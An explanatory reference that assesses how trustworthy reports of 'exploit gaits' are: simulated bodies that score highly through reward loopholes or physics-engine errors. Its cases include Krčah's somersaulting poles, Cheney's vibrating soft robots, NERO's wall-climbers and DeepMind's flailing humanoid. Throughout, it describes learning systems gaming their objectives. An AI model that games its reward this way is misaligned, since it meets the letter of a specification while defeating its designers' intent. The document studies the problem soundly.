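# How Reliable Are Reports of Exploit Gaits in Reinforcement Learning? Sources, Retellings and Reproducible Runs

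## What an exploit gait is and what makes a report of one reliable

An exploit gait is a way of moving that earns a simulated body a high score through a loophole in the objective or an error in the simulator, against the task designer's intent. The usual examples are walkers that slide on their sides, topple forward, spin or vibrate across the floor instead of taking the steps the designer expected. They come from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to increase a numerical reward, and from the older field of evolutionary computation, which breeds solutions over many generations. Exploit gaits are a kind of specification gaming, which Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, define as behaviour that satisfies the letter of an objective without achieving the intended outcome.

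Writers on AI safety often use these cases to show how hard it is to write down what one wants. Most of the cases reached the public as video clips, blog posts, researchers' recollections or rows in crowd-sourced lists, among them the master list that Victoria Krakovna began in April 2018. The people who collect the stories worry about their accuracy. In *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), Lehman, Clune and colleagues gathered anecdotes in writing because they thought oral tradition "prone to error and outright loss". In *AI Finds A Way* (2026), Dharna, Lu and colleagues put out a call for more, and said of the stories researchers pass on by word of mouth, "we do not know to what extent they are true".

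### How a simulated walker learns to move

In the Farama Foundation's *Walker2D*, a standard test task, the body has a torso and two legs, each with a thigh, shin and foot. Six motorised hinges join these seven pieces. The body can move only forwards, backwards, up and down. A physics engine (here MuJoCo, which is commonly used in this research) computes how the pieces move and collide in slices of 0.002 seconds. After every four slices, the policy acts. This is the trained rule, often a neural network, that turns what the body senses into forces. It takes in 17 numbers, such as the height and lean of the torso and the angles of the joints, and outputs six torques between −1 and 1. An episode lasts at most 1,000 of these actions, or eight simulated seconds, and ends early if the walker falls.

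At first the policy produces twitches and falls. The learning algorithm runs many episodes, trying variations, adding up the reward each episode earned and shifting the policy towards whatever earned more. It has no example of a walk to copy. The policy's starting values, a slight jitter in the opening pose and the variations the algorithm tries are all random, and a single number, the seed, fixes them. The same code with another seed can produce a quite different gait.

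### What the reward counts

At each step the *Walker2D* task pays out the following sum, in its default settings:

reward = 1 (for staying upright) + forward speed in metres per second − 0.001 × (sum of the six squared torques)

"Upright" has a generous meaning here. The torso, which starts at a height of 1.25, may sink to 0.8 and lean up to one radian, about 57 degrees, before the episode ends. The charge for effort is tiny. All six motors at full torque cost 0.006 a step, and an extra six millimetres per second of speed pays that back. Four invented gaits show what follows:

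| Invented gait | Speed (m/s) | Effort cost per step | Reward per step | Total for the episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stands still | 0 | about 0 | 1.000 | 1,000 |
| Walks naturally | 1.4 | 0.002 | 2.398 | 2,398 |
| Skitters at a 50-degree lean, motors at their limit | 2.0 | 0.006 | 2.994 | 2,994 |
| Dives forward and falls after 60 steps | 4.0 | 0.006 | 4.994 | 300 |

The bonus and the fall rule discourage the dive, which scores the most per step but the least overall. They don't discourage the skitter, which scores about 600 points more than the natural walk because the formula has no term for alternating feet, a level head or anything else that makes a gait look like walking.

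Other tasks combine the same reward terms with different weights. In *Emergence of Locomotion Behaviours in Rich Environments*, Heess, TB and colleagues (2017) rewarded three different bodies mainly for forward speed, with a small penalty on torque and, for the humanoid, a bonus for not falling. They describe successes with hand-designed rewards as brittle, because even a slight change in the formula can produce unexpected results.

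A large bonus for staying upright can make a score misleading. Mania, Guy and Recht (2018) point out in *Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning* that one version of the humanoid task gives 5 points for each step without a fall, so a humanoid that stands still for a whole episode scores nearly 5,000. Earlier researchers had set 2,500 as the score for success on a humanoid task, so a reader who saw only the score could mistake standing still for running.

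### Loophole, simulator error or merely an odd gait

Reports tend to run together three different things, and an invented case of each keeps them apart.

A reward loophole is a gap between the stated objective and the intended behaviour, and a policy can exploit it even when the simulated physics is correct. Suppose a designer wants a humanoid to walk but rewards only forward speed, and the trained body drops onto all fours and gallops. A real body with the same motors could do the same.

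A simulator error is a fault in the simulated physics that gives the body force or energy it should not have. Suppose the engine checks for contact with the floor too rarely. A foot that stamps hard enough is already below the surface at the next check, and the engine pushes it out with a large corrective force. The body learns to tap one toe very fast, and the corrective force drives it forward with energy its motors did not supply.

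Some odd gaits exploit nothing. Suppose a walker hops on its left leg at one metre per second, while the same code with another seed produces a two-legged run at three metres per second. The hop is a poor local optimum, meaning that every small change to the policy lowers the score, though a very different policy would do much better. The designer's objective already gave a higher score to the intended behaviour, but the training run got stuck before reaching it.

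All three have real counterparts. Lehman and colleagues recount that in the early 1990s Karl Sims scored evolving virtual creatures on their average speed over ten simulated seconds, and got tall, rigid bodies that fell over. Gravity worked as it should, so this was a loophole. In the same collection, Nick Cheney and colleagues evolved soft robots that used an error in the physics to vibrate across the ground. Their simulator took coarser time steps for bodies with fewer cells, so tiny bodies sank into the floor between steps and the engine pushed them out again. As for local optima, *Trust Region Policy Optimization* (2015), which introduced the widely used learning algorithm of that name (TRPO), notes that a hopper or walker could reach a certain score by balancing on the spot.

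Some cases don't fit neatly into one category. The standing humanoid is partly a loophole, since the bonus rewards something nobody wanted, and partly a local optimum, since Mania and colleagues trained humanoids that scored higher, averaging more than 11,500 points. They did this by subtracting the bonus during training. Dharna and colleagues, who sort their cases into flawed rewards and badly constrained environments, call the boundary "necessarily fuzzy". In one of their StarCraft II cases, trained agents ran out of the zone in which the training program controlled them, and the game's own competent software took over and fought for them. Dharna and colleagues file this under the environment because the researchers repaired the environment. They add that a penalty in the reward would have put it in the other category, so the label depends on the repair. A better test for gaits is whether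 a real body with the same motors could move that way on a real floor.

An exploit also has to go against someone's intent, which the reward formula does not record. Krakovna and colleagues put desirable and undesirable surprises on one spectrum and say there is no objective way to tell them apart. In *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning*, Salimans, Ho and colleagues (2017) reported humanoids that walked sideways and backwards, and presented these gaits as evidence of a strength of the method, its wide exploration. If a retelling left out what the researchers wanted, readers could easily mistake the same gaits for exploits.

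### Why the learning method matters

Many stories that circulate as reinforcement learning come from evolutionary algorithms. A typical reinforcement learning algorithm varies the actions: the policy tries slightly different torques from step to step, and the algorithm strengthens the choices that were followed by more reward. An evolutionary algorithm varies whole policies. It makes a population of altered copies, runs each for a complete episode, looks only at the total score (the "fitness") and builds the next population from the best. *EvoRL* (2025) notes that these methods don't need gradients. Some evolutionary systems also vary the body. Sims's creatures grew tall to suit the loophole, which a learner with a fixed body cannot do, so they are weak evidence about reinforcement learning. The method can also change which gaits turn up. Salimans and colleagues report that their sideways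 and backwards walkers "are never observed with TRPO", though the strength of that evidence depends on how many TRPO runs were watched. Dharna and colleagues argue instead that the two families routinely find similar exploits, and compare an evolved six-legged robot that flipped onto its back with a humanoid that glided on its hips. This comparison is weak support for "routinely", especially since the algorithm behind the humanoid combines policy gradients, a reinforcement learning technique, with ideas from evolutionary search. A careful report names the algorithm, because the methods differ and researchers disagree about which ones count as reinforcement learning. Salimans and colleagues offer evolution strategies as an alternative to reinforcement learning, while Mania and colleagues count a close relative, random search over policy parameters, as a form of it.

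### Three questions to put to any report

Judging a report of an exploit gait involves asking whether the run happened as described, whether the stated cause is right, and how often the gait occurs. A source can answer one of these questions without answering the other two.

Footage is good evidence that something happened. Krakovna and colleagues illustrate simulator bugs with a clip from a 2019 video by the YouTube channel Code Bullet, in which a block figure folds its legs beneath it and slides along the ground. The clip cannot show whether the figure slid because the engine computed a wrong force or because the floor was slippery and the reward was for distance. It also cannot show how many other runs ended the same way.

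First-hand accounts can leave the cause just as unclear. The humanoid that glided on its hips comes from Batra and colleagues, who told Dharna and colleagues that they had removed the rule that ends an episode when the torso drops too low. The humanoid fell over at once and learned to push itself along with its hips, keeping its torso and hands in the air and its feet almost always off the ground. Dharna and colleagues describe this as the exploitation of bugs in a hand-built physics engine, but the account includes no faulty force, only a rule that the researchers removed on purpose to see what would happen. The engine's friction may also have been wrong, but the account doesn't show whether it was.

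Someone who has the code can separate the causes by changing one thing at a time. If the gait depends on a simulator error, a shorter time step or a different engine should slow it down or make it disappear. A gait that exploits a loophole in the reward should persist under more accurate physics and disappear when the designer rewrites the reward. If other seeds reach higher scores with an ordinary gait under the same reward and physics, the odd gait was probably a poor local optimum. The report on the vibrating soft robots is fairly good on this point, because Lehman and colleagues explain the whole mechanism, from the coarse time step to the corrective force, and list the repairs, which were more damping at the ground, a larger minimum body size and a new calculation of the time step. They do not say how many of the evolved robots vibrated.

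Most reports are weakest on how often a gait occurs, since people write down the run that surprised them and forget the dull ones. Even a large experiment can leave this out. Mania and colleagues ran their random search on 100 seeds per task, when three to six were common. On the seeds where training went slowly, they found humanoids that hopped on one leg, walked backwards or moved in a swirl. They argue that their evaluation shows how prevalent such gaits are, but they don't report how many seeds produced each one.

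The same work shows that the cause of a gait can be uncertain even when its occurrence is not. Mania and colleagues attribute the odd gaits to locally optimal behaviour. *A Tour of Reinforcement Learning* (2018), a survey that discusses the same random search method, says the benchmark tasks in general seem to be more about "taking advantage of simulation approximations" in MuJoCo than about learning a reasonable walk. Both explanations could be true, but a more accurate physics engine should change the gaits if approximations drive the scores, whereas the local optima would remain if they are the cause.

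### Five grades of evidence

The scale below is this reference's own device, not an established standard. It grades how far an outsider can check that the gait occurred.

- *Reproduced*: an independent party obtained the gait.
- *Rerunnable*: the code, the settings and the environment version are public, so that an outsider could try. (The version matters because maintainers change the physics and the reward between releases.)
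- *Recorded*: there is a first-hand account with footage or figures.
- *Testified*: there is a first-hand account in words only.
- *Retold*: nobody has located a first-hand account.

Each case takes the grade of the best source in its provenance, the chain that leads from a report back to the run. A third-hand blog post does not lower a case's grade to "retold" if the researcher's own video survives. The hip-gliding humanoid counts as "testified" because Batra and colleagues sent in a written account of it. The odd humanoid gaits of Mania and colleagues count as "rerunnable" because the researchers published their code and named the release of the tasks they used, although an outsider may have to try many seeds before a one-legged hop appears.

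A report can earn a high grade and still be wrong about the cause. An independent team can obtain a sliding gait on the first attempt, for example, and blame the physics engine for behavior that the reward caused. A researcher's memory of a vibrating robot from a deleted project may be accurate, but it gets a low grade because outsiders can't check it.

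## First-hand accounts collected from researchers

Several of the best-known reports of exploit gaits are based on researchers' memories of their own experiments. Lehman and colleagues gathered many of these stories, first in 2018 and then in a journal version in 2020. Their collection has a recruitment method, a sample and a selection step, so it makes sense to read it as a study and ask what conclusions its design can support.

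### How the organisers gathered and chose the stories

Joel Lehman, Jeff Clune and Dusan Misevic sent a call for anecdotes to mailing lists in digital evolution, the field that evolves programs, robots and artificial organisms inside computers. They chose from 90 submissions to make what they call a "greatest hits" collection of 32 anecdotes. Everyone who had co-authored a chosen submission became a co-author of the resulting article, which has 53 authors.

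These accounts are unusually close to the events because the people who ran the experiments signed the text. In many cases, colleagues who had worked on the same project also signed it and could have objected to a mistake. But the offer of authorship also gave contributors a reason to tell a good story. The organisers don't say how they chose the stories or what was in the submissions they left out. Clune, who helped choose them, had also co-authored the original papers behind two of the cases below, the vibrating soft robots and the six-legged robot, so he had a stake in those stories.

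Lehman and colleagues give three reasons why such stories rarely reach journals. Many scientists consider surprise too subjective to report. The surprises were often irrelevant to the research question or got in the way of studying it. And by convention, articles present only the final, successful experiments. A researcher who finds a bug fixes it, reruns the experiment and publishes the second result. If that is right, an exploit's absence from the original paper is only weak evidence against the story.

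In their abstract, Lehman and colleagues call the collection "fact-checked", and they later write that they wanted to "collect and validate the true stories from the original scientists". They don't describe any checking procedure, so a reader can't tell who checked the stories, whether anyone compared them with old code, logs or recordings, or whether any submission failed. Perhaps the original researchers simply confirmed the text. That would catch errors the organisers had introduced, but not errors in a contributor's own memory.

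It is also hard to tell which details come from a published paper and which from memory. Lehman and colleagues describe small wheeled robots that lit up on finding food but then drove behind it, so that rivals couldn't see the light. They mark that last detail as "personal communication", but in the locomotion stories they cite a paper for the experiment as a whole.

### Krčah's jumping poles

Peter Krčah, of Charles University in Prague, bred simulated creatures to jump as high as possible. According to Lehman and colleagues, he tried two ways of scoring a jump, and each had a loophole.

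The first score was the greatest height that the creature's centre of gravity reached during the test. It produced creatures about 15 cm tall that jumped about 7 cm off the ground, and occasionally a tall, motionless tower. If a 15 cm creature has its weight spread evenly, its centre of gravity starts at 7.5 cm, and a 7 cm jump lifts it to 14.5 cm. A motionless tower with evenly spread weight scores higher than that if it is more than 29 cm tall.

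Krčah then changed the score to the greatest height reached by the block that had started lowest. A motionless tower gets almost nothing under this rule, because its lowest block stays on the ground. Some of the new creatures were nevertheless extremely tall, and their scores had improved nearly tenfold. When Krčah watched them move, he saw that they were somersaulting rather than jumping. Each was a long, thin pole with a few large blocks at the top. It kicked its foot off the ground and fell head first, and the foot swung into the air as the body turned over. Since the foot had started as the lowest block, the somersault counted as an enormous jump.

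This is a reward loophole. The story doesn't require faulty physics, since a real pole with a motor strong enough for the kick could topple the same way. The repair had closed one gap between the score and the intended behaviour but opened another. Judged by the numbers alone, the result would have looked like a success, which is why Lehman and colleagues advise researchers to look regularly at what their simulated solutions do.

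Lehman and colleagues don't give the baseline for the "nearly tenfold" figure. If they mean nearly ten times the earlier jumps of 7 cm, the foot rose nearly 70 cm. But the first score measured the centre of gravity and the second measured the lowest block, so that ratio would compare two different quantities. The baseline may instead have been an ordinary jumper under the second score, in which case the ratio is valid but the height in centimetres is unknown.

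*Towards Efficient Evolutionary Design of Autonomous Robots* (Krčah, 2008) proposes an algorithm that evolves a robot's body together with the neural network that controls it. This fits the story, since a pole-shaped body could not have appeared if the algorithm could change only the controller. The source for the heights, the towers and the somersaults is the collection, which Krčah co-authored. It includes the measurements, pictures of the fall and a link to a video, so the case counts as "recorded".

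### Cheney's vibrating soft robots

As the previous section explained, the vibrating robots of Nick Cheney and his colleagues got their energy from the simulator, which took longer time steps for smaller bodies and pushed them back out when they sank into the floor. Lehman and colleagues add that the simulator varied the step to save computing time, and that the bodies shrank to only a few cells as they evolved.

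An invented example shows where the free energy comes from. Suppose a body of 1 kg comes down at 1 metre per second and the engine checks for contact every 0.01 seconds. The body travels 1 cm between checks. In the most extreme case it is just above the floor at one check and a full centimetre below it at the next. Suppose also that the engine treats the floor as a stiff spring, which pushes back harder the deeper the body is, with a stiffness of 10,000 newtons per metre. At a depth of 1 cm the push is 100 newtons, about ten times the body's weight, and the energy in the spring is

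½ × 10,000 × 0.01² = 0.5 joules.

A 1 kg body landing at 1 metre per second has 0.5 joules of kinetic energy. On a real springy floor, it would use all of that energy to press the spring down by a centimetre. The spring would then return the energy, and the body would leave at the speed at which it arrived (ignoring gravity and friction). In the simulation, the body passes through the first centimetre without resistance, so it still has its 0.5 joules when the spring adds another 0.5. It leaves the floor with 1 joule, at about 1.4 metres per second, although neither its muscles nor gravity supplied the extra energy.

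Most contacts add less energy than this, because the body usually crosses the surface partway through a step. If every crossing point is equally likely, the average energy gain is a third of the maximum, or about 0.17 joules. A body that touches the ground ten times a second would still gain 1.7 watts.

The length of the step matters a great deal. In this simple model, the most extreme bounce multiplies the body's energy by

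1 + stiffness × (time step)² ÷ mass.

With a step of 0.01 seconds the result is 2, so the energy doubles. With 0.001 seconds it is 1.01, a gain of one per cent, which a little friction would cancel. The formula also gives a larger gain for a lighter body, so in the model shrinking would help in two ways, by lengthening the step and reducing the mass. All three repairs that Lehman and colleagues list make sense on this account. More damping at the ground removes energy at each contact, a larger minimum size rules out tiny bodies, and a new calculation of the time step reduces the depth of penetration.

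In the original paper, *Unshackling Evolution*, Cheney, MacCurdy and colleagues (2013) describe soft robots made of small cubes, some of which swell and shrink rhythmically like muscles. The basic score was the distance the robot's centre of mass moved in ten of these cycles. They ran each condition 35 times, with 30 robots in a population and 1,000 generations. They don't mention a varying time step, undetected ground penetration or a repair. Those details come only from the collection, but Cheney, MacCurdy and their two co-authors also co-wrote that, so they are the best witnesses available.

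A reader who checks the 2013 paper for confirmation could easily mistake an ordinary gait for the exploit. Cheney and colleagues describe a gait called the "Jitter (or Bouncer)", in which the robot moves forward by bouncing its back section up and down. They treat it as a legitimate way of moving and count how many runs produced it. These robots have long bodies, often with a large back section, whereas the exploiters had only a few cells. The Jitter could still depend partly on a remaining error in the simulated physics, which an outsider could test by running the same robots with a shorter time step.

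The vibrating robots may also have shrunk because of how they were scored. In one condition of the 2013 paper, Cheney and colleagues reduced a robot's score in proportion to the number of cubes it used. A robot that filled 400 of the 1,000 available places had its distance multiplied by 0.6, while one that filled only ten would have kept 99 per cent. This penalty favours small bodies even if the physics is perfect. Lehman and colleagues attribute the shrinking to the time step and don't say whether this penalty was in use when the vibrating robots appeared, but their explanation of the vibration is convincing either way.

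The case is graded "recorded" because the collection includes a sequence of frames showing one of the robots drifting across the ground. It might be possible to raise the grade, since Cheney and colleagues write that they archived their evolved robots, data, source code and settings in the public Dryad Digital Repository. *Simulating the Evolution of Soft and Rigid Body Robots* (Kriegman, Cappelle and colleagues, 2017) also presents Evosoro, a tool for running the same family of soft-body simulators from Python. But if the archived code comes from the final experiments, it probably includes the repairs. An outsider would have to undo them, and Lehman and colleagues don't give the old values for the damping, the minimum size or the time step.

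### The wall-walkers in NERO

NERO, short for NeuroEvolving Robotic Operatives, is a 2005 video game in which computer-controlled robots evolve as the game runs. Players put up walls to teach their robots to go around obstacles. Lehman and colleagues report that, during development, the robots evolved a wiggle that carried them straight up the walls and over the top. The developers traced this to a little-known bug in Torque, the game's commercial-style engine, and fixed it. After that, the robots walked around the walls.

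On this account the gait depended on a simulator error, since no ordinary robot can wiggle its way up a smooth vertical wall. The repair is some evidence for that, but its strength depends on what the developers changed. If the climbing stopped after they corrected a faulty collision force, that fault was very probably the cause. But blocking robots from leaving the ground would have stopped the climbing whatever its cause. Lehman and colleagues don't say which repair the developers made, what the bug did or how a wiggle triggered it, so an outsider has much less information than in the case of the soft robots.

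According to the collection, the robots "consistently" evolved the wiggle, a stronger claim about frequency than it makes for the other cases. The witnesses are also good, since Kenneth Stanley and Risto Miikkulainen, who wrote the cited paper on the game with one other researcher, both signed the collection. But the story comes with no picture, video or measurement, so on this evidence the grade is "testified".

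### The six-legged robot that walked on its elbows

Antoine Cully and his colleagues wanted a robot that could recover quickly from an injury such as a broken leg. Lehman and colleagues describe how, before any damage occurred, an evolutionary algorithm called MAP-Elites built a large stock of gaits in simulation. The damaged robot could then try gaits from this stock in the real world and, in under two minutes, find one that still worked.

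MAP-Elites divides the possible gaits into a grid of cells and keeps the fastest one it finds for each cell. Here a gait's cell depended on the fraction of time that each of the six feet touched the ground. One cell might hold the fastest gait in which every foot was down half the time, and another the fastest in which one foot never touched the ground.

One cell was for gaits in which none of the six feet ever touched the ground. The team assumed it would stay empty, but the algorithm filled it. A video showed the simulated robot flipping onto its back and walking on its elbows with its feet in the air.

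The robot began the test the right way up but could still score zero, because the measurement started later. In a caption, Lehman and colleagues explain that the simulation ignored the first few tenths of a second in order to measure the settled gait and not the starting position, which gave the robot time to flip over. Another caption shows how easily such a story changes. It describes the supposedly impossible task as walking without using any of the robot's legs, whereas the text describes it as walking without the feet touching the ground. Only the text's version fits what the robot did, since it walked on its elbows, which are part of its legs.

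It is doubtful that this gait is an exploit. The team asked for the fastest gait in every cell and got one for a cell where they had not expected any. Lehman and colleagues list the story under "unexpected, yet valid" solutions, separately from the flawed scores and software bugs. As the previous section mentioned, Dharna and colleagues later grouped the robot with the hip-gliding humanoid as an example of similar exploits. They describe the same gait but imply that it went against the team's wishes, which the first-hand account doesn't support.

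The occurrence itself is well documented. The original paper's four authors all signed the collection, which also contains images of the gait and a link to a video, so the case is "recorded". The recording shows a simulation, however, and Lehman and colleagues do not report that the physical robot ever walked on its elbows.

The collection also includes an odd way of moving in real robots. Richard Watson and Sevan Ficici evolved controllers for small two-wheeled robots that had to drive towards a light. Some of the robots backed into the light, and others reached it by spinning in loops. If the spinning had appeared in a simulator, someone might well have retold it as a story about a bug, but there was no simulation and so no faulty physics engine to blame. Watson and Ficici found that a very large range of control settings produces spinning, while a direct approach needs a delicate balance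 between the wheels. Spinning also worked better at high motor speeds, and spinning robots were less likely to get stuck in corners.

### Old memories and missing counts

The stories vary widely in age and in how much they reveal about frequency. Each age below is counted from the publication of the cited work, or the release of the game, to the first version of the collection in 2018, so the events are somewhat older than listed.

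| Case | Minimum age in 2018 | How often the behaviour occurred |
|---|---|---|
| Krčah's towers and poles | 10 years | Towers "occasionally", poles in "some" creatures |
| Cheney's vibrating robots | 5 years | Not stated |
| NERO wall-walkers | 13 years | "Consistently" |
| Elbow-walking hexapod | 3 years | One cell of the grid, number of runs not stated |
| Spinning light-seekers | 19 years | Some of the robots |

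The oldest stories in the collection, including those about Karl Sims's creatures, go back more than twenty years. A researcher is unlikely to forget that a robot climbed a wall, but could more easily forget which version of the score was in use or how many runs went the same way. Lehman and colleagues warn readers who find the surprises obvious about hindsight bias, the tendency to think that an outcome was more predictable than it was. The same bias could affect the contributors, since someone who has fixed a bug and told the story for years may remember the diagnosis as quicker and more certain than it was.

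None of the five cases comes with a count of affected runs, though at least one other anecdote in the collection says how often a result appeared. Lehman and colleagues report that digital organisms evolved the ability to compare two numbers in about half of the replicate populations. Richard Lenski and his colleagues kept count because they had set out to study how that ability evolves, whereas no one had set out to study vibrating robots.

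Lehman and colleagues conclude from the number and variety of their examples that surprise is common in digital evolution, but their design can't support this. They asked for surprises, received 90 submissions and kept the most striking. They don't report how many people saw the call or how many experiments those people had run. Ninety surprises would be 9 per cent of 1,000 experiments but less than 0.1 per cent of 100,000. Many researchers with good stories may also have ignored the call, which would make the true rate higher. Lehman and colleagues suggest surveying researchers on how often they are surprised, but note that this would still depend on self-reports. For exploit gaits, it would be more useful to run the same experiment with many seeds and count the gaits.

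## Video clips as evidence

A clip records how a body moved, which is the detail that memory and retelling are most likely to distort. A viewer can check whether a figure slid or somersaulted. But the footage usually doesn't include the reward, the seed, the physics settings, the number of other runs or why someone chose this one.

### What footage can show about the physics

Sometimes a viewer can get a hint of the cause from the movement. On a level floor, friction should slow a body that slides without moving its limbs. If the friction coefficient is 0.5, a body that starts at 2 metres per second should stop after

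2² ÷ (2 × 0.5 × 9.8) = 0.41 metres.

If a body in a clip slides for ten metres at a steady speed without pushing itself along, either the floor is almost frictionless or the physics engine is supplying energy. A second figure that stops normally on the same floor would count against the low-friction explanation.

However, video can hide fast vibration, so limbs that look still may be moving. Suppose that a physics engine computes 60 steps a second and a leg flips between two positions at every step. The leg completes 30 cycles a second, so in a recording at 30 frames a second, every frame shows it in the same position and it looks motionless. The *Walker2D* policy described earlier acts 125 times a second. If it reversed a torque at every action, the joint would shake 62.5 times a second, and a recording at the same frame rate would show a slow wobble of 2.5 cycles a second. Some of the best-known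 simulator exploits depend on fast vibration, so a viewer may be unable to diagnose them from video alone.

### The legs that hook together

Code Bullet's sliding figure comes from "AI Learns to Walk", a 2019 entertainment video. Two widely read sources repeat the case, and neither cites anything older than the video.

A public copy of the master list, *Specification Gaming Examples*, has the case under the title "Evolved creatures - self-intersection". According to this entry, the creatures exploit a quirk in Box2D, a physics engine for two-dimensional games, by clipping one leg into the other and sliding on "phantom forces". The link opens the video at 8:06. In the DeepMind post of April 2020, Krakovna and colleagues present the slide as a simulator bug. They write of a "simulated robot" that was supposed to learn to walk, and they don't mention Box2D or evolution.

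Neither source names the learning algorithm. The list's title implies an evolutionary one, but the DeepMind post is mainly about reinforcement learning, so its readers would probably assume the walker used that. Code Bullet describes another of his projects, SnakeFusion, as using a genetic algorithm and neural networks, which makes evolution the better guess for the walker too. Since this is only a guess based on that project, a careful writer would leave the method out when citing the clip.

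The cause is also less certain than either source suggests. In a 2D world, a walker's legs can't swing past each other unless they overlap, so its designer has a good reason to let one leg pass through the other. If Code Bullet did this, the overlap was intentional and produced no force. Otherwise, the engine would have pushed the overlapping legs apart, which could have given the body free energy, much as the floor did for the vibrating soft robots.

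Even then, the explanation is incomplete. A physics engine normally pushes two overlapping parts apart with equal and opposite forces, which cancel out across the whole body. The figure's centre of mass can speed up horizontally only if something outside the body pushes it, and here that could only be the floor. So forces between the legs would have to act indirectly, perhaps by shaking the legs so that they grip the floor on one stroke and slip on the next. Alternatively, the engine may have applied unequal forces, which would be a more serious bug, or the figure's own motors may have driven an ordinary wriggle, with no bug involved.

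Krakovna and colleagues define the task specification broadly enough to include the training environment, and they say that the underlying problem is a designer's mistaken assumption rather than the bug itself. If the slide turned out to be a reward loophole, it would still be an example of specification gaming, but not of a simulator bug, which is what they chose the clip to illustrate. Neither they nor the master list cites a diagnosis by Code Bullet, a test with different physics settings or a reproduction of the gait.

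An outsider with the walker's source code could probably settle most of this by looking up the learning method, checking whether the legs were allowed to collide and rerunning the slide with a shorter time step. Code Bullet describes his GitHub page as the place where he will upload the source code for all his videos. Without the walker's code, the case counts as "recorded", because his own footage shows the gait.

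### The humanoid with the flailing arms

The maker's explanation of the Code Bullet clip is hard to find. DeepMind's researchers published a detailed account alongside the video of their running humanoid, but many viewers explained the gait without using that account.

The video, which accompanied the 2017 work on rich environments by Heess and colleagues, shows a humanoid crossing gaps, hurdles and walls, in some scenes with its arms flailing. Tech Insider published a version with a caption that described the AI as learning "without any prior guidance" and the result as "as impressive as it is goofy". The caption is preserved in HN Theater's *Hacker News Comments on Google's DeepMind AI Just Taught Itself To Walk*. Cosmos repeated it word for word in *Watch an artificial intelligence learn to walk* (2017). Science Space Robots observed in *Google's DeepMind AI Learns How to Walk* (2017)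 that the legs moved in a familiar way while the arms went "all over the place".

Viewers soon offered explanations. In *Maybe Don't Force Your Rapidly Developing AI to Play QWOP?* (2017), a discussion on the community site MetaFilter, commenters suggested that:

- the simulation left out how tiring it is to wave one's arms, or left out air resistance;
- the arms helped with balance, or acted as bumpers against walls;
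- the flailing was a leftover from an early stage of training;
- the algorithm was exploiting bugs in the simulated physics;
- the search had settled on a style that was better than its near neighbours but not the best overall.

The first of these was popular. A commenter on Hacker News also wrote that the humanoid needed "some energy constraint". But the reward already had one. At each step, the humanoid received

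reward = min(v, 4) − 0.005 × (v² + s²) − 0.05 × y² − 0.02 × (sum of squared torques) + 0.02

v is the forward speed in metres per second, s is the sideways speed and y is the distance from the centre of the track. The 4 caps the reward for speed, and Heess and colleagues say they usually use that value. The fourth term penalises effort.

The penalty is small, however. Suppose that each torque can range from −1 to 1, and that six of the humanoid's 21 motors drive its arms. Running all six at full power subtracts 0.02 × 6 = 0.12 from the reward at each step. A humanoid running at 3 metres per second receives nearly 3 a step before the penalty, so flailing its arms reduces its reward by about 4 per cent. Running an eighth of a metre per second faster would offset that. The commenters were therefore right that the reward did little to discourage wasted effort, although they were wrong that effort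 carried no penalty.

The formula also qualifies the phrase "without any prior guidance." The humanoid had no human movement to copy, but its reward had several terms, and the episode ended when its head came too close to its feet or, in another version, to the ground. Some press coverage included the additional terms. downes.ca's *Google DeepMind AI learns to creatively move around obstacles*, which carries text from the technology site Engadget, mentions incentives and penalties on top of the reward for speed.

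The commenter who suspected bugs in the physics cited the odd knee movement and joked that nobody had coded in knee pain. But missing knee pain would mean that the reward lacked a penalty, and such a loophole would explain the movement without any error in the physics. Heess and colleagues don't report a simulator error. They also tested the humanoid on see-saws and with random pushes to its torso, and judged it moderately robust. A gait that depended on a delicate simulator error would probably have worked poorly under these changes. This is only weak evidence against a bug, because they judged robustness by eye.

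Their own explanation is closest to the last one on the list. They write that the humanoid has so many joints that it is prone to "exploit redundancies in the task specification", to get stuck in local optima, or both. They don't define "redundancies", but they probably mean that the reward gives many movements roughly the same score. If so, the arms may flail because their movement barely affects the reward. That would differ from a typical exploit, where the unwanted behaviour scores higher than the intended one.

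When Heess and colleagues trained the humanoid with different seeds, its behaviour varied a great deal. Some of the differences came with differences in learning speed or final score, which they took as a sign of local optima. Others did not, which suggested alternative strategies that worked equally well. Viewers of the video could not make this comparison, and Heess and colleagues don't say which group the flailing belongs to. Training the same humanoid with its arms fixed in place would give more evidence. If it ran more slowly or fell more often, the arms were probably doing something useful.

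It's also debatable whether the gait went against anyone's intent. In a post published three days before the MetaFilter discussion, *Producing flexible behaviours in simulated environments*, Heess, Merel and Wang (2017) said that movements learned from scratch "often do not look human-like" and presented imitation of recorded human motion as a separate line of work. So they knew about the odd movements and didn't treat them as a failure of the experiment, which aimed to get jumping, turning and crouching from a simple reward. But the research paper calls some of the humanoid's gaits "visually unsatisfactory", so the research team would have preferred others. The best description may be an odd gait of uncertain cause. The evidence that it occurred is "recorded", with unusually complete information about the reward.

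### Choosing one clip from many runs

Heess and colleagues write that, for each terrain, they obtained several humanoids that performed well and had visually pleasing gaits. They describe the video as a set of highlights that includes some less appealing gaits. They don't report how many humanoids they trained, so a viewer can't work out how common either kind of gait was.

The effect of choosing is easy to underestimate. If each run has a 5 per cent chance of producing an odd gait, independently of the others, then the chance that 20 runs produce at least one is

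1 − 0.95²⁰ = 0.64.

If one run in 20 produces an odd gait on average, a researcher who makes 20 runs and posts the strangest has a 64 per cent chance of posting an odd gait. The table gives the same calculation for other rates.

| Share of runs with the odd gait | At least one in 5 runs | At least one in 20 runs | At least one in 100 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 18% | 63% |
| 5% | 23% | 64% | 99% |
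| 20% | 67% | 99% | nearly 100% |

A clip chosen for its strangeness is poor evidence of how often a gait occurs. If the gait appears in 1 per cent of runs in one experiment and half the runs in another, a clip of a randomly picked run from the second is 50 times as likely to show it. If the researchers make 20 runs and post the strangest, the chances that the clip shows the gait are 18 per cent in the first experiment and almost 100 per cent in the second, a ratio of only about 5.5. With 100 runs the ratio drops to 1.6, and the clip is almost no evidence of which experiment produced it.

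The same calculation applies to attractive gaits. If 95 per cent of runs were ugly, a researcher with 20 runs would still have a 64 per cent chance of getting at least one attractive gait to show. A polished demonstration video is therefore no better evidence that odd gaits are rare than a blooper is that they are common.

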